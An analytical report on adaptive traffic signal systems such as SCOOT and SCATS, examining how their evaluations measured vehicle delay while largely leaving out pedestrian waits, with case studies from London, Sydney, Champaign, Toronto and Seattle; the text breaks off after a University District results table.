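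For example, a junction might stop all traffic for a pedestrian phase. Vehicles cannot use 24 seconds of each cycle, including a 6-second walk signal. The two vehicle phases are equal, and each serves lanes that carry 540 vehicles an hour.

| | Original timings | 3 more seconds of walk signal, same target | 3 more seconds of walk signal, higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation target | 90% | 90% | 96% |
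| Cycle time | 72 s | 81 s | 72 s |
| Average pedestrian wait | 30 s | 32 s | 28 s |

The change in the last column raises drivers' average delay from 43 seconds to about 93, according to Webster's formula, if traffic stays at that level indefinitely. The increase would be much smaller over a few cycles, so it makes sense to use the feature only while a crowd is waiting.

SCOOT could not count waiting pedestrians, so Jackman and Hutt describe a proxy, the time between the end of the walk signal and the next button press, averaged over many cycles. If pedestrians arrive at random, one every 20 seconds on average, the proxy is about 20 seconds. If they arrive every 5 seconds, it is about 5. This gives a reasonable idea of whether a crossing is generally busy, but it cannot identify a particular cycle in which a crowd arrives from a train, because the crowd still registers as one press.

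Jackman and Hutt also realised that a count of people who obey the signal would be incomplete. They suggested using the number who cross on red to measure how poorly the signal served pedestrians.

By 2011 the feature had been used to some extent in London but had not spread widely. According to TRL's *Pedestrian SCOOT System* (2014), it worked in five-minute intervals and used a timetable to classify demand as low, medium or high. Transport for London commissioned a version that used detectors to adjust each walk signal to the crowd, and tried it outside Balham and Tooting Bec Underground stations.

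TRL lists several benefits for pedestrians but gives no figures for them. It reports two figures as results, a 12.5% cut in delay and a 4.6% cut in the number of times vehicles stop. Jackman and Hutt had published the same figures in 2011 for SCOOT's effect on traffic at newly connected junctions, so these figures cannot be results of the pedestrian trials. Four years after the trials began, Lakache and Smart counted seven locations with pedestrian SCOOT in a city with 6,300 traffic signals.

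### The Manly trial

Sydney tried a similar idea a decade after London. At Manly Wharf, ferries can increase the number of pedestrians from a dozen to more than a thousand in minutes. In *SCATS Research and Development*, de Kock describes a trial there by Transport for NSW, the state transport agency, which began in August 2024 and took its current form in June 2025. Three thermal cameras measure how much of the waiting area is occupied. They work in rain and darkness and don't record identifiable faces. SCATS shows the walk signal for 6 seconds if less than 8% of the area is occupied, 9 seconds up to 15%, 12 seconds up to 27%, and 15 seconds above that, however large the crowd.

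The trial's main result is a 34% fall in risky crossings, which the NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports as a 34% drop in people stepping out on the flashing red signal. But de Kock counts each instance once, however many people stepped out, so the number of people may have fallen by more or less than 34%. A fall is plausible, since a longer walk signal gives people at the back of the crowd time to set off before the red starts flashing.

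Neither source reports how long pedestrians waited, how much vehicles were delayed, how many people researchers observed or which dates they compared. The dates matter because this is a beach suburb and the new system went live at the start of winter. The government also credits the system with more frequent walk signals and shorter waits, but de Kock's settings only lengthen the signals. On a 120-second cycle, lengthening the walk signal from 6 to 15 seconds would cut the average wait from 54 to 46 seconds for people who arrive at random. Someone who gets off a ferry just after the signal ends would still wait for most of the cycle.

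Transport for NSW planned a second site in Parramatta, in western Sydney, for 2026 to test whether optical cameras can reliably detect vehicles and bicycles as well as pedestrians. Adelaide's trials also include crossings that respond to the number of people waiting, according to RAA, a South Australian motoring organisation.

### Green for pedestrians until a vehicle comes

Transport for London has better evidence for a simpler change, tested at 18 crossings away from junctions. The walk signal stays on until a detector picks up an approaching vehicle, so drivers rather than pedestrians have to trigger a change. *Green Person Authority* (2021), the trial report, found that this gave pedestrians an average of 56 extra minutes of green between 7am and 7pm. At each crossing, pedestrians saved a combined 1.3 hours a day, and their compliance with the signal rose by an average of 13%. Journey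 times for buses and general traffic hardly changed. Nobody measured the effect on cyclists' journey times.

The benefit again depended on traffic volume. Crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles in the twelve hours, or about one every six seconds, gained 60 to 120 minutes of pedestrian green. Busier ones gained 10 to 35 minutes. At some sites, engineers had tried to guarantee pedestrians a turn by forcing the signal back to pedestrian green after a maximum time, even if vehicles were still coming. More drivers ran the red light there, and Transport for London switched off that guarantee everywhere. It kept the part of the scheme that gives pedestrians time when vehicles don't need it.

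### Cyclists as traffic

Cyclists on their own track are easier to add than pedestrians, because SCOOT can treat them as another stream of vehicles. TRL had developed a version for dedicated cycle lanes, originally for Beijing, years before London began a trial on Cable Street in 2015 with radar and heat sensors. According to road.cc, the deputy mayor, Isabel Dedring, said that cyclists had until then been invisible to the system.

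The London version, Cycle SCOOT, uses one detector upstream and another at the stop line, and includes cyclists in the junction's normal optimisation. Transport for London's *Network Operation* gives measurements for five periods of the day. Delay per cyclist fell by 46% in the morning peak and 36% in the evening peak, hardly changed in the middle of the day, and rose by 18% overnight. The average fall is 15% if each period counts equally, but would probably be larger if weighted by the number of cyclists, since many more ride in the peaks. Transport for London reduces the measured average to 40% of its value, without explanation, to reach its official headline figure of 6%.

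Vehicle delay rose by 1.5% on average and by 5% in the evening peak. Vehicle flow fell by 5.5% in the same comparison, which would normally reduce delay, so Cycle SCOOT may have added more delay than was measured. The added delay still looks modest beside the cyclists' gains in the peaks.

Offsets can help cyclists without any detectors. On Nørrebrogade, a street in Copenhagen, engineers timed 12 signals for people riding at 20 km/h. The signals average about 200 metres apart, so the green moves from one to the next in 36 seconds. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers the distance in 18 seconds and arrives too early. Klaus Bondam, the city's technical and environmental mayor, chose the speed partly because children and older people could keep up, as quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Traffic Signals Timed for Bicycling* (2007). A faster wave would have suited fit commuters better but left slower riders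 at red lights.

According to the European Cyclists' Federation's *Green wave for cyclists*, average cycling speed rose from 15.1 to 20.7 km/h, which saves nearly two and a half minutes over 2.2 km. An evaluation cited by the Centre for Public Impact found a smaller gain, a 17% cut in travel time for people riding out of the city at 20 km/h. The engineers coordinated the cyclists' green wave with one for buses, allowing for time at stops. The cyclists' wave favours traffic into the centre until noon and then out of it until 6pm, so cyclists going the other way don't benefit. ITS International describes a newer Copenhagen system that detects groups of cyclists and holds the green for them, which could help in either direction.

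### Three ways to include a group

Transport for London describes SCOOT as able to optimise for general traffic, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, but the system doesn't account for all these groups in the same way. Cycle SCOOT includes cyclists in the objective. Active bus priority is a rule that briefly overrides the objective. The pedestrian feature relaxes a constraint, the limit on vehicle saturation, to allow a longer walk signal.

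When a group of road users has its own term in the objective, the system responds continuously to changes in their numbers, and nobody has to decide when they deserve help. This requires continuous measurement, which is why Cycle SCOOT depends on segregated tracks. The term can also weight groups implicitly. SCOOT's split optimiser compares degrees of saturation, so it gives a cycle track and a traffic lane that are both at 95% equal priority for green time, even if the track carries three times as many people.

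Rules are easier for outsiders to understand and for cities to adjust. One rule, for example, is to hold a green for up to 20 seconds for a bus unless another approach would exceed 100% saturation. Because of that exception, a bus gets little help at a crowded junction, whereas Sydney's trams get full priority almost everywhere. A rule triggered by one vehicle also relies on a good prediction of when that vehicle will arrive.

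Adjusting a constraint is the cheapest approach, since engineers can raise a saturation target or lower the maximum cycle time without installing anything. But the optimiser's objective still doesn't reward reducing pedestrian delay any further.

For pedestrians, it is probably best to include their waits in the objective where cameras can count them, and to set a firm maximum wait. A ferry crowd would then have more influence than a single press of a button does now. The maximum would protect someone crossing alone late at night, whose wait would count for very little against a steady stream of cars.

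## What have evaluations of adaptive signals measured, and what did they leave out?

The main field evaluations of adaptive signals measured vehicle travel times, and several found that vehicle delay fell by 10 to 20%. The size of the reduction depends heavily on which signal timings the new system replaced and which roads the researchers measured. One study that measured every approach to a set of junctions found that most of them got worse. Very few evaluations timed pedestrians.

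### SCOOT in Glasgow and Coventry

TRL compared SCOOT with freshly calculated fixed-time plans, a demanding standard. Engineers collected new traffic counts, calculated the plans with TRANSYT, and checked them on the street. Each method of control ran for about ten working days. In four periods of each day, drivers took instrumented family cars along sixteen fixed routes at the average speed of the traffic, and the cars recorded the distance covered every second. The researchers weighted these journeys by measured traffic flows to represent all vehicles in the area, and corrected for differences in traffic volume between days.

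Hunt and colleagues report the following changes in journey time under SCOOT:

| | Morning peak | Off-peak | Evening peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Glasgow, 40 signals | +1% (not significant) | −7% | −6% |
| Foleshill Road, Coventry, 9 signals | −5% (not significant) | −4% | −8% |
| Spon End, Coventry, 13 signals | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

Over the whole day, journey times fell by about 6% in Glasgow and 5.5% on Foleshill Road in Coventry. The team converted these figures into delay by allowing for the time a car would have taken without stopping. Delay fell by 12% in Glasgow and 27% on Foleshill Road, but drivers in Glasgow saved more time, roughly 14 seconds per kilometre compared with 7. The percentage was higher in Coventry because the signals were further apart and drivers had been losing less time at them to begin with. A percentage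 cut in delay is therefore a poor way to compare two cities unless the original delay is also known.

In Spon End, delays at two junctions cancelled out the savings elsewhere. At one, SCOOT ran a right-turn phase in every cycle, although few drivers needed it for most of the day, and journeys through the junction took 15% longer. The other was the junction with the disruptive pedestrian phase, described earlier, where engineers went back to double-cycling. They corrected the settings at both and timed vehicles again. Hunt and colleagues then estimated that SCOOT would have cut delay in Spon End by 5%, assuming nothing else had changed.

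Retuning a system after a disappointing result can make it look better than it is, but here it made little difference to the headline saving of 12%. Weighting each area by its number of signals gives an average saving of about 13% with the revised estimate for Spon End, and 12% if Spon End's saving is counted as zero.

The surveys also measured real journeys instead of using SCOOT's own estimates of queues, so errors in its traffic model could not have produced the savings. However, the researchers judged SCOOT by vehicle delay, which was also the main term in its performance index. That is a good test of whether an optimiser works, but it cannot show whether the objective was right. In Glasgow's shopping streets, TRL timed cars but not the many people crossing the same junctions on foot.

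### Old timings make new systems look better

Fixed-time plans get worse as traffic patterns change. In Leicester, engineers recalculated the plans for 39 signals after about six years, and peak-period journey times fell by about 16% without any adaptive control. From this, Hunt and colleagues inferred that an ageing plan adds 4 or 5% to delay each year, while another study suggested 3%. They expected SCOOT's advantage to grow from 12% to more than 20% where the existing plans were three to five years old.

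Suppose drivers in a city lose 100 hours a day under a new timing plan and would lose 88 under SCOOT. If delay under the plan grows by 4% a year, drivers will lose 117 hours a day after four years. A city that then installs SCOOT can truthfully report a 25% cut, but updating the old plan would have saved 17 of those 29 hours.

The comparison with old plans is still useful to a city that would never have the staff to update them, because SCOOT does that work automatically, but the comparison is misleading when a city is choosing between an adaptive system and regular retiming.

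The U.S. Department of Transportation's *In Toronto, Canada, an adaptive signal control system reduced travel time* (2000) summarises Toronto's first SCOOT evaluation, which used on-street measurements from May and June 1993, when SCOOT controlled 75 signals. Travel time fell by 8%, delay by 17% and stops by 22%. These results are hard to interpret because the summary does not describe the timings that SCOOT replaced. Delay fell by more than the 12% average in the British trials, but older timing plans in Toronto could explain the difference as easily as a better installation.

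More recent results come from London, where Jackman and Hutt write that every junction added to SCOOT gets a before-and-after study. These studies found the 12.5% cut in delay and 4.6% cut in stops mentioned earlier. Studying every new junction prevents anyone from choosing only the successful ones. But Jackman and Hutt worked for TRL, which develops SCOOT, and they don't say how old the previous timings were or how the studies measured delay and stops.

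London had already decided by then to expand SCOOT to another 1,000 junctions, based on a computer simulation. In 2009, Transport for London and TRL simulated fixed-time control, SCOOT, and SCOOT with longer cycles under current traffic, 10% more traffic, 20% more traffic and an incident. The simulation measured vehicle delay, vehicle stops and emissions, and predicted a benefit to road users of about £90,000 per junction in the first year.

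Leaving out pedestrians matters most in the option with longer cycles. If the walk signal lasts 6 seconds and appears in every cycle, lengthening the cycle from 90 to 100 seconds adds about 5 seconds to the average pedestrian's wait. At a junction where 20,000 people cross each day, this adds about 10,000 hours of waiting a year. At an illustrative £6 an hour, the cost is about £61,000, or two-thirds of the predicted benefit. With 5,000 people a day, the cost would be about a sixth of the benefit. Counting pedestrians' delay might not have changed the decision at most of the 1,000 junctions, but it could have done so at the busiest crossings.

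### Every approach on Neil Street

Adaptive signals can speed up a main road by taking green time from the streets that cross it. Researchers who only drive along the main road will record the faster trips but miss the added delay on the cross streets. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, Benekohal, Garshasebi and colleagues (2019) avoided this by using video of every approach to five junctions on Neil Street in Champaign, Illinois.

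The state's transport department had chosen SynchroGreen, Trafficware's adaptive system, through competitive bidding. Trafficware tuned it after installation in 2015, and more tuning followed shortly before the survey. Such tuning usually favours the new system, especially if nobody gives the old timings the same attention. The results may also be better than a city would get a few years later, when the vendor's engineers have left.

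The signals ran on coordinated fixed-time plans in February and March 2017, and SynchroGreen controlled them in April. The periods were so close together that long-term changes in traffic could hardly have affected the comparison. The researchers used the videos to count vehicles and queues during the morning, noon and evening peak hours. They analysed 57 "lane groups", each made up of the lanes for one movement on one approach during one of those hours. Nearly all were for traffic going straight ahead.

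| Number of lane groups | Significant increase | No significant change | Significant decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic volume | 4 | 41 | 12 |
| Delay | 23 | 32 | 2 |
| Queue length | 20 | 37 | 0 |

The study's abstract puts the share of lane groups with longer delays at 56%, but the detailed test results show 40%. At the study's significance level, chance alone would produce only one or two significant changes in each row.

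Benekohal and colleagues then combined the three measures into one rating and left out a lane group with very little traffic. Of the remaining 56 lane groups, 3 improved (5%), 18 did not change (32%) and 35 got worse (63%). The 35 include 7 where delay and queues stayed the same but traffic fell, which the researchers counted as worse because fewer vehicles should have meant shorter waits. If those 7 are counted as unchanged instead, 28 of the 56 (50%) still got worse.

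Side streets were not the only losers. On Neil Street itself, 19 of 30 lane groups got worse, compared with 16 of 26 on the streets that cross it. But the results for Kirby Avenue at noon show how a main-road survey could mislead:

| Approach | Average time stopped, fixed-time plan | Average time stopped, SynchroGreen | Vehicles per cycle under SynchroGreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Street northbound | 20 s | 14 s | 11 |
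| Neil Street southbound | 17 s | 23 s (not significant) | 9 |
| Kirby Avenue eastbound | 25 s | 62 s | 7 |
| Kirby Avenue westbound | 15 s | 32 s | 6 |

A test car driven north along Neil Street would have recorded 30% less delay at this junction. In each cycle, northbound drivers saved about 65 seconds in total, while drivers on Kirby Avenue lost about 370. The main reason was a shift in green time, with the average eastbound green falling from 34 seconds to 23 in a 110-second cycle.

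### What the researchers could and could not explain

Benekohal and colleagues found a likely cause for 20 of the 35 cases that got worse. In some, groups of cars reached the signals at worse moments. On the southbound approach to Devonshire Drive in the evening peak, for example, cars arrived at a good time in 89% of cycles under the fixed-time plan and only 33% under SynchroGreen. In six cases, the green became shorter while the cycle stayed about the same length. In three cases, including one of those six, traffic increased and SynchroGreen did not respond enough.

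SynchroGreen also miscounted vehicles. At St. Mary's Road at noon, it recorded 285 northbound vehicles in an hour, while the researchers counted 539. It undercounted on most approaches but sometimes overcounted a side street because cars on the main road set off the side street's detectors. An evaluation based on the system's own counts would have included these errors.

Several of the explanations only describe the failure in more detail. Timing the greens to suit approaching groups of cars is a central part of an adaptive system's job, so poorly timed arrivals do not excuse the failure. The researchers also list a rise in the share of vehicles that had to stop, which nearly restates that delays got longer. They found no reasonable explanation for the other 15 cases.

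For most lane groups, the researchers analysed one hour on one day under each type of control, or about 30 cycles. Their statistical test allows for differences between cycles but not between days, so an unusual day could look like an effect of the system. TRL's ten days per method greatly reduced this risk. Chance is an unlikely explanation for worse results at all five junctions, although the April figures all come from three days in the same week. The study is good evidence that an adaptive system can make traffic worse even after careful tuning, but it covers one product on one street, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

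The study considers pedestrians only as a possible cause of delay to vehicles. At Stadium Drive, when somebody crossed Neil Street on foot, the side street got more green and Neil Street got less. But people crossed Neil Street in 28% of cycles under SynchroGreen and 29% under the fixed-time plan, so pedestrian crossings can't explain why drivers waited longer after the change.

The researchers did not time the pedestrians, who probably waited longer too, at least in the morning. At four of the five junctions, the average morning cycle rose from 110 seconds to about 120. With a 6-second walk signal in every cycle, the longer cycle would add 5 seconds to pedestrians' average wait.

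### Measuring more than cars

Evaluations that include other road users tend to measure the group that a change was meant to help. Transport for London, for example, timed cyclists when it tested Cycle SCOOT and pedestrians when it tested crossings that stay green for them. Evaluations are more informative when they also measure the groups likely to lose out, as an early study of streetcar priority in Toronto did. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the study found that total streetcar delay fell by 35%, with no significant effect on side-street queues.

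In *Evaluating variations of advanced multimodal signal control strategies for urban corridors*, Knezevic, Vukojevic and Stevanovic (2026) compared cars, buses and pedestrians directly in a simulation of five signals on Second Avenue in Pittsburgh. They calibrated the model with traffic data from April 2024 and tested fixed-time control and several forms of vehicle-actuated control, always with priority for late buses.

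At peak times, coordinated vehicle-actuated control gave cars and buses the least delay, but fixed-time control was best for pedestrians. Fixed timings let pedestrians cross at regular intervals. A vehicle-actuated controller may postpone or shorten the pedestrian phase when vehicles are competing for green time or to keep signals on the main road coordinated.

There was less conflict outside the peaks. Uncoordinated vehicle-actuated control worked well for buses and pedestrians because each junction could serve the side street when needed and then return to the main road. Features to protect pedestrians, such as a longer red for vehicles when someone was crossing slowly, added little vehicle delay at any time of day.

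Knezevic and colleagues conclude that vehicle-actuated control with bus priority gives the best overall performance. But pedestrians do better under fixed timings in the peaks, so counting their delay can change which controller is best, depending on how much weight it gets. The paper states no weights. The study is a simulation and did not include a fully adaptive system like SCOOT or SCATS.

### When faster roads attract more traffic

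If new signals make a road faster, some people may switch to it from other roads, other times of day or public transport. Knezevic and colleagues mention this effect, called induced demand, as a drawback of adding traffic lanes. Better signal timings also add capacity, so they can have the same effect.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use a road and each is delayed by 60 seconds. New signals cut the delay, the road attracts another 100 vehicles an hour, and the average delay settles at 56 seconds. Delay per vehicle has fallen by 7%, but total delay on the road has risen by 3%. Drivers may still be better off overall, because the newcomers presumably had worse journeys before. But a survey soon after the change would overstate the lasting benefit to the original drivers.

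Hunt and colleagues corrected their journey times to a common level of traffic. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the timings, since ordinary changes in traffic could otherwise hide or exaggerate it. But the correction would also remove the effect of any traffic that SCOOT had attracted.

Pedestrians can lose from this process even if drivers gain. In the earlier crossroads example, 7% more traffic raised the average pedestrian's wait under SCOOT from 21 seconds to 30. A before-and-after study that measures only vehicles would miss this, however long the study ran.

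### Toronto's pilot and its "AI" signals

By about 2017, Toronto's SCOOT system was becoming obsolete and expensive to run. The city reviewed possible replacements against criteria that included priority for public transport, road safety, maintenance and lifetime cost, and then tested two systems. The trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer reported that InSync, an American system that uses cameras to measure queues, would run at 10 junctions on Yonge Street and SCATS at 12 in the east end.

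Testing the two systems on different streets made them hard to compare. Yonge Street might have had less room for improvement, or better timings to start with. Alternating each system with up-to-date fixed-time plans on the same street would have solved part of this problem, and running both systems on each street would have solved most of it.

The measures of success for Yonge Street also focused on vehicles. *Smart-er Congestion Management in Ward 25*, a page by city councillor Jaye Robinson, says the city would judge the project by how much it reduced overall delay for "travellers". But staff planned to compare vehicle delay, stops and travel time, and not pedestrian delay.

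In the City of Toronto's *MoveTO 2021-25* (2020), staff called SCATS "the only successful solution" and asked the council to approve a contract of up to C$23.8 million without competitive bidding. The city's web page on its signal systems also mentions successful results from the pilot but gives no delay figures for any group. Staff had proposed "smart" signals at 500 junctions over five years, and the city had installed 187 by the end of 2025.

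The next group of signals attracted attention as an AI project. CP24's *AI-controlled traffic lights coming to Yonge Street as part of Toronto's plan* (2026) reported that the city planned about 50 more that year at C$55,000 each, beginning on Yonge Street in North York. The city lists this stretch, from Mill Street to Steeles Avenue, as a SCATS route, so the "AI" signals use a system whose development began in the early 1970s, although the software has changed since then.

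Roger Browne, the city's director for congestion and network management, told reporters that a recent test had gone well. He said the system could match the staff who adjust signals remotely, and sometimes do slightly better. This comparison is useful if the aim is to free staff for more complicated junctions downtown, which Browne gave as one benefit. But a system that matches the operators may also reproduce their priorities. CP24 reports no figures from the test and does not mention pedestrian delay.

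The reasons for choosing Yonge Street were also mainly about traffic flow. Local councillor Lily Cheng's *Willowdale to Receive Half of Toronto's New Smart Signals in 2026* lists heavy north–south demand, several lanes and good prospects for shorter travel times. Cheng also told CP24 that the North York Centre area expects another 100,000 people. Many of them will presumably need to cross Yonge Street on foot, and they will wait longer if the city lets SCATS lengthen the cycle and give the extra time to the main road, as Dublin does in some places.

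Toronto's main measure of congestion, the Travel Time Index, would not show this. It divides the time a vehicle journey takes by the time it would take on an uncongested road. The City of Toronto's *Congestion Management Plan 2026-2028* reports that the index for the evening peak fell by 8% downtown and 2% across the city between 2024 and 2025. The plan notes that the city was expanding smart signals during this period, but the city also introduced fees for closing roads and hired more traffic agents, and the index can't separate the effects of these measures. It also fell most downtown, whereas Browne recommends smart signals mainly for the suburbs.

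Toronto already has some of the equipment for a broader evaluation. Before an expansion planned for 2025, the city had cameras at 242 junctions that counted pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. Where a junction has both these cameras and SCATS, staff could combine the counts with a log of when each walk signal came on. That would give a reasonable estimate of total pedestrian delay before and after the change, without timing pedestrians by hand.

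## What happened when pedestrian waits were challenged in Seattle and Sydney?

Seattle and Sydney both changed their signals in favour of pedestrians and then checked whether traffic suffered. In 2017, after residents complained about a new SCOOT system, Seattle lengthened the walk signals at six junctions. In 2018, Sydney shortened the signal cycles in its city centre. Neither city reported serious harm to traffic, so some of the time pedestrians had spent waiting was probably of little or no benefit to drivers. The evidence is thin because Seattle reported on only two weeks of traffic, and the most detailed figures from Sydney come from a campaign group's summary of government documents.

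### SCOOT on Mercer Street

Mercer Street connects the I-5 motorway with South Lake Union and Uptown, two busy neighbourhoods in the north of central Seattle. In the early 2010s the city rebuilt it as a two-way road. According to The Urbanist, a local news site, travel times stayed about the same because far more cars used the new road. This looks like the induced demand described in the previous section.

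The Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) then turned to adaptive signals. According to *Deploying SCOOT in Seattle* (2017), published by the supplier, Siemens, SDOT compared several systems, including SCATS, and chose SCOOT because it suited the city's other traffic systems and would be practical to maintain. SCOOT controlled 33 junctions on Mercer Street and two parallel streets, and Siemens' data show it running from 27 March 2017. The city's project page gave the aim as "to keep people driving moving".

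The city had detectors for cars, buses and bicycles, but pedestrians got a walk signal only if they pressed a button. Engineers also shortened the walk signal, so it could end long before the green light for cars going the same way.

Pedestrians soon noticed the effects. *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (Ostrow, 2017), an advocate's account, describes signals that skipped the walk phase for two or more cycles, or switched from "walk" to "don't walk" and back during a single green. Campaigners filmed people sprinting across or giving up, and a blind man crossing against the light. At one crossing, they reported that the walk signal lasted 11 seconds while cars had a green light for 55. Someone who arrived just after the walk signal ended would have waited through the remaining 44 seconds of green and then the whole red.

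### Minutes saved and minutes lost

Ostrow reports that the city's first figures were mixed even for drivers. Eastbound trips along the corridor were 18 seconds faster in the morning and 2.7 minutes faster in the evening, but westbound trips got slower. By the end of July, Siemens put the eastbound evening gain at 6.2 minutes and the average cut in travel time during the busiest peak hours at 21%.

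Better tuning or the season might explain why the evening gain more than doubled. Siemens compared SCOOT with 16 weekdays in March, and traffic is often lighter in July. Its headline saving of 36.4 hours a year per vehicle also looks too high. The figure is for someone who drives west in the morning and east in the evening. Siemens gives savings of 0.7 and 6.2 minutes for those trips, which add up to about 30 hours over the 260 weekdays in a year.

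Siemens counted 8,785 eastbound vehicles in the three-hour evening peak. If they all drove the full length of the corridor, even the smaller gain of 2.7 minutes each would save about 395 hours in total. If pedestrians waited an extra minute at each crossing, they would have to make nearly 24,000 crossings in the same three hours to cancel that saving. So a count of everybody's delay might still have favoured SCOOT eastbound in the evening peak, but it would also have had to include westbound drivers, people on the side streets and bus passengers.

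Nobody could do that sum properly, because the city had not measured pedestrian delay. Ostrow made this criticism in June 2017, and Siemens' paper supports it. The paper lists vehicle speed, travel time, reliability, traffic volume, fuel and emissions as performance measures, but not pedestrian delay.

Ostrow also reports waits of more than three minutes. In a 120-second cycle with a 7-second walk signal, nobody should wait longer than 113 seconds. Either the cycle was much longer than 120 seconds or, as Ostrow says, the signals were skipping pedestrians' turns.

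He gives no systematic timings, and as an advocate he had reason to pick bad examples. But city officials saw the problem themselves on 30 May, when SDOT's director, Scott Kubly, and the city traffic engineer, Dongho Chang, joined a 35-person walking tour of the corridor led by neighbourhood groups. At First Avenue North the signal skipped several cycles, and the group waited several minutes to cross Mercer Street. Afterwards SDOT said it was willing to stop the skipping, lengthen walk signals, check whether new traffic had erased the drivers' gains, and include pedestrian delay in future evaluations. It did not clearly agree to automatic walk signals, even at two crossings the city had designed with pedestrians in mind.

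### The city's explanation

SDOT had already answered some of the complaints in May, in *Adapting to Mercer Street*. It argued that showing a walk signal in every cycle would be inefficient when nobody was waiting to cross, and would slow everyone else, including pedestrians crossing nearby streets.

This argument is reasonable for people crossing Mercer Street, since they may need a longer side-street green than the waiting cars do. It is much weaker for people walking along Mercer, who cross the side streets while Mercer's traffic has a green. That green is usually long, so an automatic walk signal adds little delay for anyone.

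SDOT also said that pedestrians now had more opportunities to cross Mercer, although each one might be shorter. This could benefit pedestrians, since by the pedestrian-wait formula a 7-second walk signal every 80 seconds gives an average wait of 33 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for a 20-second signal every 120 seconds. But the city published no figures for how often the walk signals appeared, and skipped phases would quickly erase the benefit.

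In a statement quoted in MyNorthwest's *Mercer Mess traffic improvement creates issues for pedestrians*, the city also said that crossing times were shorter because the system had to stay flexible enough to respond to people, vehicles and buses on the side streets. With the clearance time that must follow, a 7-second walk signal across a 60-foot side street keeps Mercer's light green for at least about 24 seconds, and a 40-second walk signal keeps it green for at least about 57. A short walk signal therefore lets SCOOT switch to the side street sooner, which helps only if SCOOT actually does so.

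### Six longer walk signals

At several junctions, it evidently didn't. In July 2017, SDOT's engineers looked at how much green SCOOT was already giving traffic along Mercer and lengthened the walk signals to use more of it. SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* lists the changes:

| Side street crossed | Walk signal before | Walk signal after |
|---|---|---|
| Fairview Avenue | 7 s | 15 s |
| Westlake Avenue | 7 s | 15 s |
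| Dexter Avenue | 7 s | 15 s |
| Terry Avenue | 7 s | 40 s |
| 6th Avenue | 7 s | 40 s |
| Taylor Avenue | 7 s | 40 s |

If the cycle lasted 120 seconds and the walk signal came on every cycle, lengthening the walk signal from 7 to 40 seconds would halve the average wait, from 53 seconds to 27. Lengthening it to 15 seconds would cut the wait to 46.

Over the next two weeks, SDOT saw no negative effect on travel times along Mercer. Two weeks is a short trial, and the city gave no measurements. But the result is to be expected, since the extra walking time fit within the green light that cars going the same way already had. At these six crossings, the original settings had given pedestrians less time to walk without making trips along Mercer any faster.

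Other drivers may have lost a little time. Cars turning off Mercer have to give way to people on the crossing, and a longer walk signal can occasionally delay the side street's green when SCOOT would have switched early. Travel times along Mercer would not show either delay.

The longer signals did not help people crossing Mercer itself, where the walking group had waited for several minutes, but a shorter cycle did. SDOT adjusted two junctions, at First Avenue North and Queen Anne Avenue, that had apparently kept the cycle long at all the neighbouring junctions. This allowed it to shorten the cycle by 12 seconds throughout Uptown. With a 7-second walk signal in every cycle, the change would save pedestrians about 6 seconds on average, and it also shortened the red for drivers and cyclists.

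Complaints continued after the correction. In September 2018, Ostrow wrote in *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk* that signals still sometimes skipped the walk phase after people had pressed the button. He also said that SDOT was still not measuring pedestrian delay, more than a year after it had said it was willing to.

Ostrow cites guidance from NACTO, an association of American city transport officials, that adaptive control should be limited to suburbs and to event venues where traffic varies a lot. This helps his case less than he suggests, because Mercer Street runs past Seattle Center, a major event venue. His stronger point is that the busiest bus routes cross Mercer, while SCOOT favoured the heavier car traffic along it. SDOT had also left bus priority out of SCOOT at first, to see how the system affected buses without it. Siemens says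 bus service was as good as before or better, but gives no bus travel times.

The city meanwhile planned to spend $10 million on adaptive signals along Denny Way, a parallel street closer to downtown, as The Urbanist reported.

### From complaints to a signal policy

Mercer's critics had to argue for each crossing separately. SDOT's *We've updated our traffic signal policy* describes the rules Seattle adopted in 2021 for all 1,100 of its signals. Walk signals would become automatic at about two-thirds of them, including every signal on a timer in the city's "urban villages", where most shops and services are. Elsewhere, and at signals not on a timer, engineers would decide case by case, using thresholds such as the number of people crossing. Adaptive signals could be among those decided case by case.

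Seattle developed the policy with help from an advisory group that included representatives of the city's pedestrian, bicycle, transit and freight advisory boards. SDOT credits the group's feedback with making automatic signals standard in more places than the department had first proposed. The city had begun reprogramming signals in spring 2020 and had nearly 480 junctions with automatic signals by the time it announced the policy.

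The policy also allows for slower walkers by basing clearance times on speeds of 2.5 to 3 feet per second instead of 3.5. On a road 60 feet wide, this raises the clearance time from 17 seconds to between 20 and 24. The change protects people who need longer to cross, but at some junctions it will lengthen the signal cycle, so pedestrians will wait longer at the kerb.

To limit those waits, the policy sets target and maximum cycle times for each type of street. Seattle Bike Blog (2020) criticized the draft, reporting a target of 50 to 90 seconds downtown and a maximum of three minutes on industrial streets. With a 7-second walk signal, the average wait is 38 seconds for a 90-second cycle and 83 seconds for a three-minute cycle. Limits based on a street's official category can also fail to reflect where people walk. The draft allowed longer cycles on Broadway than downtown, although Broadway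 had recorded more pedestrians in recent years than any other street in Seattle.

SDOT predicted that the new policy would not cause noticeable delays. It published before-and-after results for a related safety measure that gives pedestrians a few seconds' head start over turning cars. At junctions that had used the measure for at least a year, drivers hit nearly 50% fewer people on the crossings. SDOT reported no comparison with unchanged junctions, so some of that fall might have happened anyway. It also gave no before-and-after figures for how long pedestrians waited.

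### Better sensors in the University District

In June 2017, during the Mercer dispute, Seattle applied for a federal grant to make signals around the University of Washington respond to pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. The project gave the city another chance to measure pedestrian delay. Its final report, *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (2025), lists "pedestrian delay will remain the same" among the predictions the city meant to test.

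Seattle had planned to use adaptive control at 31 signals. Its existing central system proved unreliable there during brief communication failures, so the city tested a different product at six signals on 15th Avenue NE. Staff tuned the new system for several weeks in early 2025, then switched it off for a week and back on for another. They compared the two weeks using only Tuesday through Thursday of each.

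| | Adaptive control off | Adaptive control on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and truck travel time, southbound | 175 s | 156 s | −11% |
| Car and truck travel time, northbound | 149 s | 140 s | −6% |
| Average delay per vehicle, all approaches | 15.5 s | 13.7 s | −12% |
| Bus travel time, southbound, 5–9am | 84 s | 124 s | +48% |
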